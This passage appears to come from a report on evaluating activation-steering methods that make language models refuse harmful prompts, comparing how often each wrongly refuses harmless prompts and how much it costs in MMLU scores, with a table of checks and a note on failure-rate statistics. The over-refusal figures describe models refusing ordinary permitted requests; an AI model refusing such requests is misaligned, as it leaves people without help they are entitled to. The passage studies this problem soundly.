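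PatchBench's own score has the opposite weakness, because it counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the response is wrong or incoherent. With AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral refused only about 4% of harmless prompts, but its MMLU score fell by 11.9 and 10.3 points, respectively.

The figures also depend on the test prompts and the model. When GPT-4o wrote the related prompts instead of Mistral Large, CAST's average on harmless prompts fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, while the other methods changed by no more than about 2 points. In the much larger Llama-4-Scout, AST left 94.5% of harmless prompts unrefused and AlphaSteer left 74.8%, although AlphaSteer scored higher than AST in the smaller models. Canesse and colleagues tuned the methods on the same kinds of prompts they used for testing, so a developer may get worse results on unfamiliar ones. But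 they also designed the harmless prompts to be difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer mistaken refusals.

### Matching checks to claims

| Claim | Most useful checks | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The direction can control the behaviour | Matched random vectors, several strengths, new prompts | Random vectors have the same effect, or the behaviour changes only when the text breaks down |
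| The model normally uses the direction | Natural strengths, swaps of whole natural activations, silent units, ablation, unmodified prompts | The effect needs extreme values or newly active units, or doesn't match behaviour on real prompts |
| The intervention is safe to deploy | Related harmless prompts, harmful variants, broad tests of ability | Serious side effects in the model and at the strength that will be used |

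Distance from natural activations matters most for claims about how the model normally works, because results from extreme activations may not apply to ordinary inputs. It matters less for a claim that a vector controls a behaviour, which can be true even if the vector works through a hidden pathway. For deployment, the model's outputs matter more than its activations, since even a natural activation can produce an unwanted refusal.

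Testing in varied contexts helps with all three claims, but a test without failures doesn't rule them out. If an intervention causes no failures on n independent prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and the estimate applies only to prompts like the ones tested.
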